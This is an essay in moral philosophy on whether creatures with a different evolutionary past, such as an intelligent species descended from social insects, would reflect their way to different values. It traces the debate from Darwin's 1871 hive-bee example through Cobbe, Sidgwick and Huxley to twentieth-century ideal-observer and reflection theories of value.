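# Evolutionary contingency and idealized reflection: would creatures with a different evolutionary past reflect their way to different values?

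## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

A popular idea in moral philosophy is that the good is whatever people would value after idealized reflection, which means thinking things over with all the facts, no inconsistencies and as much time as they liked. Reflection has to begin from values people already hold, and natural selection shaped many of those. A creature would have started out with different values if its lineage had evolved differently. This is called evolutionary contingency, and it raises a problem for the idea. The question is whether creatures with a different evolutionary past, reflecting equally well, would end up valuing different things.

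Suppose there are two intelligent species, one descended from apes and the other from social insects. Members of the first love their own children more than other people's, keep track of favours and grudges, and badly want to go on living. Nearly all members of the second are sterile workers who raise their sisters. They care overwhelmingly about the good of the colony and hardly at all about their own survival, which matters to them mainly because it serves the colony. If both species had perfect information and endless time to reflect, the workers might come to think that each of their lives matters for its own sake, and the ape-descended parents might come to see favouring their own children as a prejudice. Or each species might end up with a more coherent version of the values it started with. Charles Darwin raised a case of this kind, about hive-bees, in 1871, and philosophers still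 disagree about it.

"Values" here covers what the philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, calls evaluative attitudes, which include desires, approvals, unreflective pulls to act and considered judgements about what one has reason to do. A creature's starting attitudes are the ones it has before idealized reflection begins. Its endpoint is the set of values it holds when reflection is complete, if it ever is. Reflectors with different starting attitudes converge if they reach the same endpoint.

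### Realism and anti-realism

How much it matters where the two species end up depends on whether realism about value is true. Street defines realism about value as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. Anti-realism is the denial of realism.

Many anti-realists agree that a worker insect can be wrong about her own reasons, because her judgement this afternoon may differ from the one she would reach on reflection. But if they tie her reasons to her own attitudes, they cannot say that she might still be wrong when every attitude she has, or would have on reflection, supports her judgement. A realist can say this, because on a realist view both species could reflect flawlessly and still miss the truth.

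A diamond serves as the illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. That the stone is carbon does not depend on what anyone thinks, and everyone could be mistaken about it. That it is worth $1,000 does depend on people: if they all thought it worth less, it would be worth less. Realists put value with the carbon. Some anti-realists put it nearer the price, and others deny that there is any such fact to place. The main families are these:

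- Ideal-attitude theories define the good as what someone would want or approve of under improved conditions. In some versions that someone is a single imaginary judge, the same for everybody, and in others it is each agent's own better-informed self.
- Constructivists think that truths about reasons come out of correct practical reasoning and do not exist apart from it. Kantian constructivists hold that some moral requirements follow from the standpoint of any agent whatever, while Humean constructivists hold that an agent's reasons follow only from that agent's own contingent values.
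- Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is voicing disapproval of it, and not describing a fact about stealing.
- Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at the truth and never hit it, rather as a sincere believer in unicorns would go wrong every time she reported seeing one.

Philosophers disagree about where realism ends and anti-realism begins. Peter Railton called his best-known paper on the subject "Moral Realism", yet Street classes his account of a person's good as anti-realist. According to Railton, roughly, what is good for Ann is what she would want herself to want if she had full information. Street points out that, on this account, if Ann's attitudes changed enough, what is good for her would change too.

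Realism is the majority view among philosophers, at least about morality. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. On a more detailed question, which allowed more than one answer, 32% favored realism that identifies moral facts with natural ones, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Ideal-attitude theories were not a separate option, so the survey gives no good estimate of how many philosophers tie value to reflection.

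### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers would expect the two species to use their endless time to seek reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state a person reaches by adjusting her particular judgements and her general principles until they support one another. Seeking this state is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

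A shop owner might believe that jobs should go to the best applicant, but also that she did nothing wrong when she hired her nephew over a stranger with more experience. These beliefs conflict, so she has to revise one. She might decide that hiring her nephew was unfair, or she might narrow the principle so that it applies to large employers but not to family shops. Suppose she narrows it, then notices that the new version also excuses the baker next door, who won't hire anyone with a foreign surname. That seems plainly wrong to her, so she revises again. She is in equilibrium when her judgments about cases no longer conflict with the principles she accepts.

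In the narrow form of the method, she would only smooth out a few irregularities in her existing views. Rawls preferred a wide form, in which she also considers every plausible rival principle, the arguments for each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and biology. Any of her judgements can be revised. For example, she could learn why natural selection favoured a special fondness for nephews, and count that explanation against the fondness.

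Street observes, however, that when we reflect on our values we test some of them by others, and treat a few as fixed, if only temporarily, while we examine the rest. Nobody steps outside all of her evaluative attitudes at once. The shop owner, for example, dropped her narrowed principle because of how the baker's conduct struck her. A reflector with no special feeling for relatives would never have had the problem. This is why an evolved starting point could matter even to a creature free to reject any part of it.

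### A schema and three claims

The process fits on one line:

endpoint = R(S, F)

S is the creature's starting attitudes, F is the facts, and R is the method of revision, whether that is reflective equilibrium or something better. The thought experiment gives both species the same F and the same R, so that only S differs. It is tempting to go straight from there to the conclusion that what is good for the insects is not what is good for the apes, but that takes three separate claims:

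1. A different evolutionary history would have given a creature a different S.
2. The difference survives R. Feed in starting attitudes as unlike as those of the two species, and R yields different endpoints.
3. The endpoint settles what is valuable for that creature.

Claim 2 is about what R would do with such a difference, whether or not evolution ever produces one. If it required evolution to produce one, anyone who rejected claim 1 would also have to reject claim 2, because there would be no difference to survive R. Claim 2 also concerns basic values, not their application. Both species might share the basic value that suffering is bad but respond differently to cold weather because it hurts one of them more.

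Writing R as a function is a simplification. Rawls allowed that one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might decide which she reaches. If so, two hives with identical starting attitudes could end up with different values merely because they considered the arguments in a different order, and a difference between the values that apes and insects reach would not by itself show that evolution was responsible.

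Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated something close to this schema, using a model from Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Each agent starts with opinions on some of seven sentences, and a fixed set of valid arguments links the sentences. The agent then adjusts its opinions and its theory in turn, looking for the highest score. Fit between theory and opinions makes up 55% of the score's weight, the theory's simplicity and reach 35%, and closeness to the initial opinions 10%.

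In Freivogel's example, an agent begins with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may shove a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and third verdicts. The agent eventually adopts this principle and gives up the verdict that the bystander may divert the trolley.

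Of 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached a full equilibrium, and in 10,440 of those the agent had only one available. Freivogel then compared 2,444 pairs of agents who shared the same stock of arguments, began from separately generated opinions and had a single endpoint each. In 648 of these pairs, about 27%, both agents reached the same endpoint. In another set of runs, the program tried every starting position free of flat contradictions. For a typical stock of arguments, 870 of those positions led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different endpoints among them. Yet for every sentence, at least one endpoint included it and another included its negation.

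The sentences were meaningless, the arguments were random, and the agents never met to compare results. Freivogel expects realistic subjects, with many more than seven sentences, to leave more endpoints open. So the numbers can't be used to estimate what apes and insects would do. The results do show that agents with different starting points can reach the same endpoint, and that sharing a method doesn't guarantee that they will.

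### Who would deny each claim

Claim 1 looks the safest of the three. Street asks what people would think had they evolved more like lions. She suggests that males would often feel that the situation called for killing cubs they had not fathered, and females would not hold it against them. In her account, selection worked on older, wordless tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels toward feeding its chicks, and reflective judgements developed on top of these and loosely follow them. She does not suppose that the judgements themselves are genetically inherited. She presents this evolutionary story as speculative but thinks its outlines are fairly secure.

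A biologist impressed by convergent evolution might still doubt that intelligent species would begin with very different attitudes. Convergent evolution is the repeated appearance of the same biological solution in unrelated lineages, such as the camera-like eyes of squid and mammals, and is distinct from convergence between reflectors. Simon Conway Morris, the palaeontologist best known for stressing it, argues in the University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 1 Life Solution* that it makes evolution far more predictable than most biologists suppose. The University of Cambridge's *Map of Life predicts ET so where is he* reports his view that limbs, brains and intelligence are "almost guaranteed" on Earth-like planets. If intelligence evolved only in species with much the same kind of social life, intelligent species might all begin with much the same attitudes. Someone who believed this could hold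 that no insect-like mind ever evolves and still accept the other two claims: that such a mind would reflect its way to insect-like values, and that those values would settle what was good for it.

Conway Morris's own predictions cover bodies, intelligence and social systems, but not values. In the University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 3 Meeting Aliens*, he expects that alien life will almost certainly include eusociality, in which most members of a colony give up breeding to serve the rest. On his view, insect-like societies are as predictable as intelligence, so one species could have both. Other biologists doubt that intelligence is predictable at all. *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (Why Evolution Is True blog, 2011) describes human mental complexity as something that evolved only once, like feathers or the elephant's trunk.

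Rationalists dispute claim 2. They can grant that evolution gave the two species very different starting attitudes but argue that good reasoning would lead both to agree on what matters most. Christine Korsgaard's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reconstructs it, begins with an agent who can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When she chooses an end, she treats it as worth pursuing because she has rationally chosen it, so she already treats her own capacity for rational choice as valuable. Other creatures have that capacity too, so to be coherent she must value it in them. A worker insect who reflectively chooses to serve her colony would therefore have to value herself, her sisters and the apes as creatures capable of rational choice.

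The two species could still differ about much else. Korsgaard also keeps claim 3, because she thinks there are no moral truths beyond the conclusions of correct reasoning. Critics object to the step from choice to the value of the chooser. They say that something can be a condition of value without having any value itself, much as a fire needs oxygen that is not itself on fire. Korsgaard later answered that the principles in question are part of what it is to be an agent, so nobody who acts can opt out of them.

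A realist can accept that evolution gave the two species different starting attitudes and that the difference survives perfect reflection, while rejecting only claim 3. On this view, the hive's endpoint is what the hive would value after reflection, which may not be what is truly valuable. Some realists treat reflective equilibrium as evidence of what is truly valuable, but evidence can mislead, and if the two species end up contradicting each other, at least one of them is wrong. Error theorists also reject claim 3, but because they think nothing has the moral properties either species would be talking about.

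Expressivists can reject it too. A human who condemns the hive's customs is voicing her own attitude. On Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism, she may also say that the customs would be wrong even if everyone's attitudes were different, and she need not defer to the hive's endpoint. A related move, rigidifying, fixes the meaning of "good" by the speakers' actual attitudes. Humans could then deny that the hive's endpoint is good, however the insects felt about it. Street replies that the insects could do the same with their own word, and the two sides would be talking past each other.

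That result follows from the three claims together. The ape-descended species calls a young worker's death for the colony a waste, the hive calls it good, and neither is mistaken. If each side means only "good by the values our own reflection would lead to", they aren't disagreeing.

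## Darwin's hive-bees and the Victorian replies, 1871 to 1894

Darwin brought up bees while trying to explain where conscience comes from. In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871, revised 1874), he agreed that the moral sense is by far the most important difference between humans and other animals, but he thought natural history could help explain it. He proposed that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as a human's.

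### Darwin's account of conscience

The argument has four steps, and it begins with feelings that many animals have. Social animals enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy for one another and help one another. Monkeys that have run through a thorny thicket pick the thorns out of each other's fur. Darwin also tells of an old baboon that came back down a mountain to lead a young one away from a pack of dogs. These feelings extend only to the animal's own group, not to its whole species.

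Darwin next adds memory to his argument. Late in the autumn, swallows often migrate and leave their last chicks to die in the nest. While a mother is feeding her chicks, her attachment to them is probably stronger than her urge to migrate, but the urge is more persistent, and she gives in to it when they are out of sight. If she had a mind as active as a human's, Darwin says, she would feel an agony of remorse at the end of the journey, because the urge would have gone and she would be unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger.

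In humans the social instinct usually outlasts the others. Hunger and the desire for revenge are strong at the time, but they fade once a man has eaten or got even, and he can hardly recall how they felt. His regard for other people is nearly always with him. So a man who has stolen food compares a faint memory of hunger with a lively sense of what his neighbours feel and think, and wishes he had acted differently. He resolves to do better next time, and Darwin calls this conscience.

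The remaining steps are language and habit. Once the members of a group can talk, they can tell one another how each should act for the common good. Because sympathy makes them care about approval, public opinion becomes a powerful guide. Habit then strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group.

This process does not determine what a conscience will demand. The animal needs a lasting instinct that sometimes loses to a passing one, and companions with opinions about its conduct, but the theory applies whatever the instinct and opinions are. Darwin thought the word "ought" merely implied an awareness that some rule of conduct exists, wherever the rule came from, and he observed that people even say a pointer ought to point.

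### The hive-bee

Darwin did not think that every intelligent social animal would develop a human moral sense, just as animals with a sense of beauty do not all admire the same things. As an extreme case, he wrote that if people "were reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees", unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, as queens do, and nobody would think of interfering.

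The bee would still have a conscience. Her impulses would conflict, she would remember which one she had followed, and she would sometimes feel that she ought to have followed the other. On this account, a worker who let a drone escape because she had stopped to feed could feel as guilty afterwards as a human who had killed her brother.

Darwin's word "reared" is ambiguous. He might mean that ordinary human babies grow up in a society organised like a hive. Their inherited feelings would be the same as ours, and any peculiarity in their consciences would come from their upbringing. Or he might mean that the human lineage had evolved as bees did, so that women were born with the instincts of worker bees. The example is about evolutionary contingency only on the second reading.

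The context favours the evolutionary reading. Darwin is discussing what would happen to "any strictly social animal", and already in the first edition he says that bees almost certainly acquired their hatred of close relatives through natural selection, because it served the community. But he would have separated upbringing from descent less sharply than a modern biologist does, since he believed that habits followed for many generations could become hereditary. He was less sure about moral habits, because he reasoned that if they were hereditary, senseless customs should be too, and he had found no evidence of that.

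Elsewhere in the same chapter, Darwin described how human morality grows. He wrote that when small tribes unite into nations, each person can see by the simplest reasoning that they should extend their sympathy to all fellow citizens, including those they have never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" keeps it from reaching people of every nation and race. Sympathy for animals comes later still. Darwin called disinterested love for all living creatures the noblest human attribute, and he thought the social instincts, with the help of intellect and habit, lead naturally to the golden rule.

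He did not ask whether bees would go the same way, but they might go part of it. A thoughtful worker could notice that the bees in the next hive are much like her sisters and begin to care about them. But the drones already live in her own hive, so extending her sympathy to other hives would not by itself protect them. She might even conclude that she ought to help the neighbours kill their drones. She wouldn't necessarily be breaking the golden rule either. If she would want her sisters to kill her once she became a burden to the colony, she could kill her brother and sincerely say that she was treating him as she would wish to be treated.

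The drones would be safer if a worker bee came to care about the happiness of each bee for its own sake. Darwin believed that humans had moved in this direction as habit, instruction and example made their sympathies wider and more tender. But humans had some sympathy for one another to begin with, and he does not say whether a worker bee has any for a drone. He also doubted that social instincts alone would ever have led people to love their enemies, which he thought had required reason, instruction and the love or fear of God. So even for humans, he did not treat the starting instincts as fully determining their values.

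### Acts and principles

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish-born moral philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, thought Darwin's argument about the hive-bees would ruin morality. She had learned much of her ethics from Kant and had pressed a translation of Kant on Darwin, who returned it within days. In February 1871 Darwin's wife, Emma, wrote to Cobbe that he would not be surprised at any degree of vigour in her attack. Emma added that she shared some of Cobbe's unease about modern thought, and called herself "a traitor in the camp".

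The attack appeared that April in Cobbe's essay "Darwinism in Morals", which Alison Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). In the part on remorse, Cobbe says that people who have injured someone usually dislike him more afterwards, and feel kindly towards him only at the end of their repentance. Darwin, she says, had theorised as if the world were "made of Darwins". She also imagines a man whose friend dies at sea. If he kills the friend accidentally while trying to save him, he feels deep regret. If he is jealous and deliberately withholds the means of rescue, he feels remorse for the rest of his life, even if nobody can ever find out. Cobbe thought Darwin could explain pity for the victim but not this remorse.

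Emma's February letter gave Darwin's answer to the point about dislike, which was that hatred, while it lasts, overpowers the social instincts and leaves no room for repentance. On Darwin's theory the two deaths also differ, because only the jealous man let a passing impulse defeat his sympathy. It is harder to reconcile the theory with Cobbe's claim that the jealous man feels he has violated justice, and not just that he has acted against a feeling that has since returned. In the second edition Darwin replied that his critics had not defined remorse, and that it seemed to differ from repentance only as rage differs from anger.

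The bees troubled Cobbe for a different reason. She believed that principles such as benevolence and truthfulness are fixed, but that no physical act is right everywhere and always. She compared these principles to geometry. People can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but they have to measure a field to learn whether the theorem applies to it. Likewise, they know by intuition that they should love their neighbours, but learn from experience what their neighbours need. There would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food, and immortals could not murder one another.

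Cobbe could therefore accept that bees would have different duties. But she could not see the workers' killing of drones as a form of benevolence, so she took Darwin to mean that the principles themselves might have been reversed. In her account, people had believed that conscience, though fallible, was like a compass needle that normally points to one true pole. Darwin was now telling them that there was "no pole at all", and that a needle pointing towards murder was as trustworthy as any other.

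To support this, she wrote that many peoples had found it useful to kill infants or the old, but none was known to have come to feel this as a moral obligation. Darwin's second edition contains an apparent counterexample. Dr Landor, a magistrate in Western Australia, reported that an Aboriginal man on his farm lost a wife to disease and said it was his duty to her to spear a woman of a distant tribe. Landor threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed for months, grew very thin and said he could neither eat nor rest. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife told Landor that he had killed a woman.

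This is a single second-hand story, and Landor never obtained legal evidence of the killing. If it is accurate, a man felt something much like remorse for *not* having killed an innocent person. That supports Darwin's view that conscience can attach to almost any rule a community holds sacred. The man and the magistrate were both human, so the story does not show that evolution caused the difference between their values.

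Darwin answered Cobbe about the bees in a letter that Emma Darwin wrote to her on 14 April 1871. He suggested that even if hive-bees acquired a moral sense, the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would "still hold sovereign sway". If bees and humans share that principle and differ only in how they must apply it, killing drones serves the hive roughly as feeding the hungry serves a human town. The example would then show that bees and humans have different duties, but not different basic values.

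Cobbe had good reason to resist, because her principle was love of one's neighbour, and she could count a drone as a neighbour. Darwin's principle was the good of the community, which he defined as rearing as many individuals as possible in full vigour and health, with all their faculties perfect. A community can do well by this standard while some of its members do very badly. In a footnote to the second edition, which misdates Cobbe's article to 1872, Darwin read her as complaining that social duty among bees would injure individuals. He replied that she had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

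The reply confuses an instinct's function with what the animal cares about. Natural selection might favour hatred of brothers because it helps the hive, but the worker might hate her brothers without any thought of the hive. Human parents don't love their children in order to leave more descendants. The bee would have to examine her hatred and decide that its service to the hive justified it before the good of the community could be her own principle, and she might decide that it didn't.

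### The superior bee

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, was the first of these writers to consider a bee who does this kind of thinking. His review of Cobbe's *Darwinism in Morals, and Other Essays* appeared in the *Academy*, a literary and scientific journal, in June 1872. According to Stone, Sidgwick argued that Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin, who was only making the harmless point that different acts would promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But Sidgwick didn't accept that an intelligent bee would go on killing. He felt sure that a "superior bee" would "aspire to a milder solution of the population question".

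Darwin's bee can remember what she did and feel bad about disobeying her instincts, but she does not ask whether she should have had those instincts. Sidgwick's bee treats killing surplus drones and queens as one way of dealing with them, and looks for a better one. In today's terms, Darwin describes a creature's starting attitudes once it has become intelligent, and Sidgwick asks what would become of those attitudes on reflection.

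Sidgwick's remark is too short to show how far reflection would change the bee's values. She might still care only about the hive and prefer a milder method because killing the drones is wasteful. Her basic values would then be those of any other worker, and she would go back to killing if it turned out to be less wasteful. Or she might prefer the milder method because the drones' deaths matter in themselves. That would be a change in her basic values, and Sidgwick does not say what would cause it. It could grow out of sympathy she already felt, in which case a bee without sympathy would never change in this way. It could also come from reason alone, as in the axiom of benevolence that Sidgwick defended in his later work and that some modern philosophers have taken up.

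In the same footnote, Darwin called Sidgwick's discussion able but doubted that the bee would find a milder method. Judging from the habits of "many or most savages", he wrote, humans had solved the population question by killing baby girls, by polyandry (in which one woman has several husbands) and by promiscuity.

This has some force as a defence of his original claim. Darwin had only supposed a bee with an intellect as active and highly developed as a human's. People who killed infants had human intellects, and in his account their communities did not reproach them for it. So if the reports he relied on were right, human-level intelligence does not guarantee mildness. But those reports came from Victorian travellers and ethnographers, who are poor authorities on what the people they described felt.

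The reply is weaker against Sidgwick. His bee is *superior*, and Darwin himself did not regard the people he cites as examples of superior reflection. He blamed what he called the low morality of "savages" on sympathy confined to the tribe, reasoning too weak to trace the wider effects of conduct, and poor self-command. A reflective bee would have overcome at least the weak reasoning. Darwin also believed that moral standards had risen over history, so he could hardly treat the acceptance of infanticide as humanity's final view. Still, this improvement doesn't prove Sidgwick right about bees, because the humans who came to condemn infanticide already loved their children.

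### Self-evidence in the hive

Cobbe had warned that if people generally accepted Darwin's theory of ethics, it would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin quoted this in his footnote and hoped that few people held their belief in virtue so weakly. In *Agnostic Morality* (1883), Cobbe repeated the warning and said she was more convinced of it than ever. Even if she was right about the effects of believing the theory, that would not make the theory false.

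Her own view of human feeling had meanwhile become rather grim. According to Stone's separate study of her philosophy, answering Darwin led her to give the emotions, especially sympathy, more weight in ethics. Yet in an 1874 essay she denied that sympathy is natural to everyone. She wrote that most animals attack a companion they see in pain, and she thought early humans had felt much the same impulse, which she named heteropathy. In her view, sympathy had spread only gradually, from the tribe to the nation and then towards all humanity and all sentient creatures, and she gave religion much of the credit.

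Cobbe could therefore accept that creatures, even humans, began with cruel instincts without giving up her fixed principles. A bee who felt nothing for drones might still come to know that killing them was wrong, but only if she had a way of knowing this that did not depend on her instincts. Cobbe thought humans had such a way of knowing, because they grasp moral axioms directly, as they grasp the axioms of geometry, and feel a certainty that experience alone could not produce.

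Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and one of Darwin's best-known defenders, attributed that certainty to a bee. In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* (1894), he argued that ethical nature grew out of the evolutionary process but necessarily opposes it, and that people should not take their morals from natural selection. In his hive, that opposition has never arisen. An organic necessity drives each member to act for the good of the whole, so that, in Huxley's words, "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights."

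He then imagines a "thoughtful drone" with a taste for moral philosophy, since the workers and queens would be too busy for it. The drone observes that workers toil all their lives for bare subsistence, which enlightened self-interest cannot explain. Nor can they have learned from experience that work is useful, because they begin as soon as they emerge from their cells. The drone therefore concludes that every bee must be born with an eternal and unchangeable moral principle. But a biologist who compares solitary bees, hive-bees and the species in between sees in the same behavior a mechanism that the struggle for existence has shaped over long ages.

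The drone argues much as Cobbe did. She too had pointed to a sense of duty that usefulness could not explain, and had inferred a law that holds for all intelligent beings. The drone would feel just as certain if natural selection had produced his conviction and no such law existed, so Cobbe would need something besides her own certainty to show that she was better placed than he was to know of such a law. Huxley's joke does not prove that there is no such law, or that humans have not grasped it.

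## Value defined by ideal reflection, 1952 to 1999

Cobbe believed in a moral law that holds whatever anyone feels. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick discussed a way to define at least a person's own good without such a law. On this proposal, a person's good is what he would want if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and imagined them vividly. In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers took up definitions of this kind, and some extended them to right and wrong.

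Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the pattern these definitions share. An action is wrong, for instance, if and only if every being of a certain sort would disapprove of it under certain conditions. The philosopher has to specify the beings and the conditions, and a useful definition describes the ideal conditions without building in the conclusions. A thing is square if and only if perfect squareness-detectors would perceive it as square, but this doesn't explain what squareness is. Similarly, saying that wrong acts are the ones people would condemn if their moral judgement were flawless doesn't explain what wrongness is.

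### Five definitions

Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, gave the best-known early version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Roughly:

x is right = any ideal observer would approve of x

An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how things are for everyone concerned. He is consistent, has no personal stake and no special feelings about particular people, and is otherwise normal.

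The theory's implications for bees depend on what "normal" means. If it means normal for a human, human-like observers determine what is right even for bees. If it means normal for some species or other, there can also be bee-like observers, who might approve of killing drones while the human-like ones disapprove. The formula requires every ideal observer to approve, so the killing would then be neither right nor wrong. Vallentyne thinks a few such gaps are acceptable in a theory of this type, but too many make it implausible. Some versions also require the observer to be perfectly benevolent. Such an observer would probably disapprove of killing the drones, but only because the definition builds in concern for them.

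Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), used no observer and looked at each person's own desires. He proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to want, and defined that as follows:

x is rational for A to want = A would still want x after cognitive psychotherapy

In cognitive psychotherapy, a person tests their desires by vividly and repeatedly thinking about the relevant facts. A man who dreads dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the dread by often reminding himself how rarely dogs bite. The therapy doesn't prescribe any values, so a desire that survives it is rational wherever it came from. A worker bee's hatred of her brothers might well survive, because she was born with it and it was never based on a mistake about them.

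Railton, whose account of a person's good appeared in 1986, made the better-informed self an adviser:

x is good for A = A with full information would want her actual self to want x

In one of Railton's examples, an ill traveller craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self, considering what the sick man needs, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton treated moral rightness separately, holding that it depends on what would be rational if the interests of everyone affected counted equally, so the drones' interests would count. But he accepted that someone may have no reason to do what is right, and a worker whose informed self cared only about the hive could be in that position.

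David Lewis, better known for his work on possible worlds, made the attitudes those of a group. The definition in Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), which first appeared in 1989, is roughly:

x is a value = we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value x

López de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, explains two of Lewis's terms. To value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. "We" refers to the speaker and everyone who shares the speaker's dispositions towards the thing in question. The group can change with the topic. A human and a bee might belong to the same "we" when the topic is pain but not when it is drone bees. Lewis did not need to predict the group's size, and it includes all reflective creatures if they would all value the same things.

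Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). He held that people inquiring into values ignore the possibility that values might differ from what they are disposed to value, because there is no such possibility. He thought anyone who disagreed should give a detailed story in which something specific is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, offers two such stories. In the first, someone cares a lot about having a spotless home but doubts that spotlessness has much value. Lewis could answer that this person doesn't want to want it. The second is theological and harder for him to dismiss, because people who believe that God determines what is valuable can easily imagine that humans are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir concludes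 that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though his definition might be worth adopting as a reform.

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, agreed that reasons depend on what people would want if fully rational, but he did not think they could differ from one rational agent to another. The account in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) comes to this:

A has a reason to do x = all fully rational agents would want themselves to do x if they were in A's circumstances

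*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) explains that Smith wanted to reconcile people's belief that moral judgements are objective with their belief that these judgements move people to act. His formula includes wants to account for motivation and the word "all" to account for objectivity.

Smith holds that a fully rational agent has every relevant true belief and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly and finding the right means to her ends. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she tries to make her desires as a whole coherent and justified. None of these conditions requires her to end up with particular desires, so it is an open question whether all fully rational agents would want the same things.

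### Do reasons require convergence?

Smith argued that there are reasons only if the desires of rational agents would converge, and that there are grounds for some confidence that they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejects both claims.

One of Smith's arguments for the first claim starts from disagreement. When one person says there is a reason to keep a promise and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if reasons depended on each person's own desires, Smith thought, each would be talking only about their own reasons. They would no more disagree than two people do when one says "I am tired" and the other says "I'm not".

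Sobel replies that two people can discuss the reasons of a third. If Ann's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating properly, there is a fact about what she would want, just as there is about how red wine affects her body, and anyone can be wrong about it. An ape-descended parent and a worker bee could agree on every fact of this kind, including that the bee has a reason to kill her brother and the parent has none, and still want different things.

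This does not explain arguments about what is good without qualification. López de Sa develops Lewis's suggestion that people who argue about value assume they are alike enough for any relativity not to matter. As long as they are, one person's "good" and the other's "not good" do contradict each other. If a human argued with a bee about drones, that assumption would be false.

Smith's other argument is about arbitrariness. He had made it at greater length in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), written for the same symposium as Lewis's paper. He was answering the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who compared moral people to volunteers who band together to fight for liberty and justice. Foot pointed out that the citizens of besieged Leningrad did not panic at the thought that only their shared love of the city, which reason did not require of them, kept the Germans out. She asked why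 people who love justice should need anything more.

Smith replied that someone from Leningrad knows she would have loved Berlin had she grown up there. So she may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for her to *disapprove* of them for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were like that, a just person could dislike a selfish one but could not think he had made a mistake. And people don't have to take their dislikes very seriously. Smith disliked constant grinning, for example, but would readily have given up the dislike if someone had offered him a way to do it and a reason.

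An evolutionary past is an even larger accident than a birthplace, so the argument is directly relevant to the bees. But it shows only that people want their moral concerns to be more than accidents, which doesn't establish that they are. Smith recognized this limit in his 1989 paper, where he aimed to show that we *think of* moral requirements as requirements of reason and allowed that we might be wrong to suppose there are any.

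Sobel argues that the charge of arbitrariness assumes what Smith needs to prove. Sobel prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and could be fully rational without that preference, yet it gives him a reason to choose chocolate. He sees no confusion in saying the same of a person's larger projects. He also finds it hard to believe that all reasons depend on universal convergence, because then nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain if some rational agents failed to converge.

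Smith's main evidence that rational agents would converge was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can discover. Disputes that once looked hopeless have ended partly through argument, and bad reasoning plainly contributes to some of those that remain. People who disagree also share a good deal without noticing it, including words such as "cruel" that both describe and evaluate.

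Sobel does not think this history supports the conclusion. Many of the arguments that produced agreement contained errors of fact or logic, reached people who were badly placed to object, or came from speakers who were persuasive for other reasons. A great many relied on religious authority. Shared words like "cruel" show that people already agree, but not that reason led them to agree. Smith's claim also covers all possible rational agents, however different they were to begin with, so agreement among actual humans would not be enough. If it were, people could make themselves right by killing everyone who disagreed. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

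### A fully rational bee

A reflective worker bee is a harder case than any culture Sobel had in mind. Suppose she meets all of Smith's conditions and still wants to kill her brothers in the autumn, when they eat honey the colony needs.

Smith could try treating her urge as a taste. He preferred beer to wine, but agreed that if he had preferred wine, he would have had a reason to go to a good wine bar. He counted the preference as part of a person's circumstances, so beer drinkers and wine drinkers could agree on what to do given either preference. Humans and bees might likewise agree that anyone with an urge to kill drones should act on it and anyone without the urge should not.

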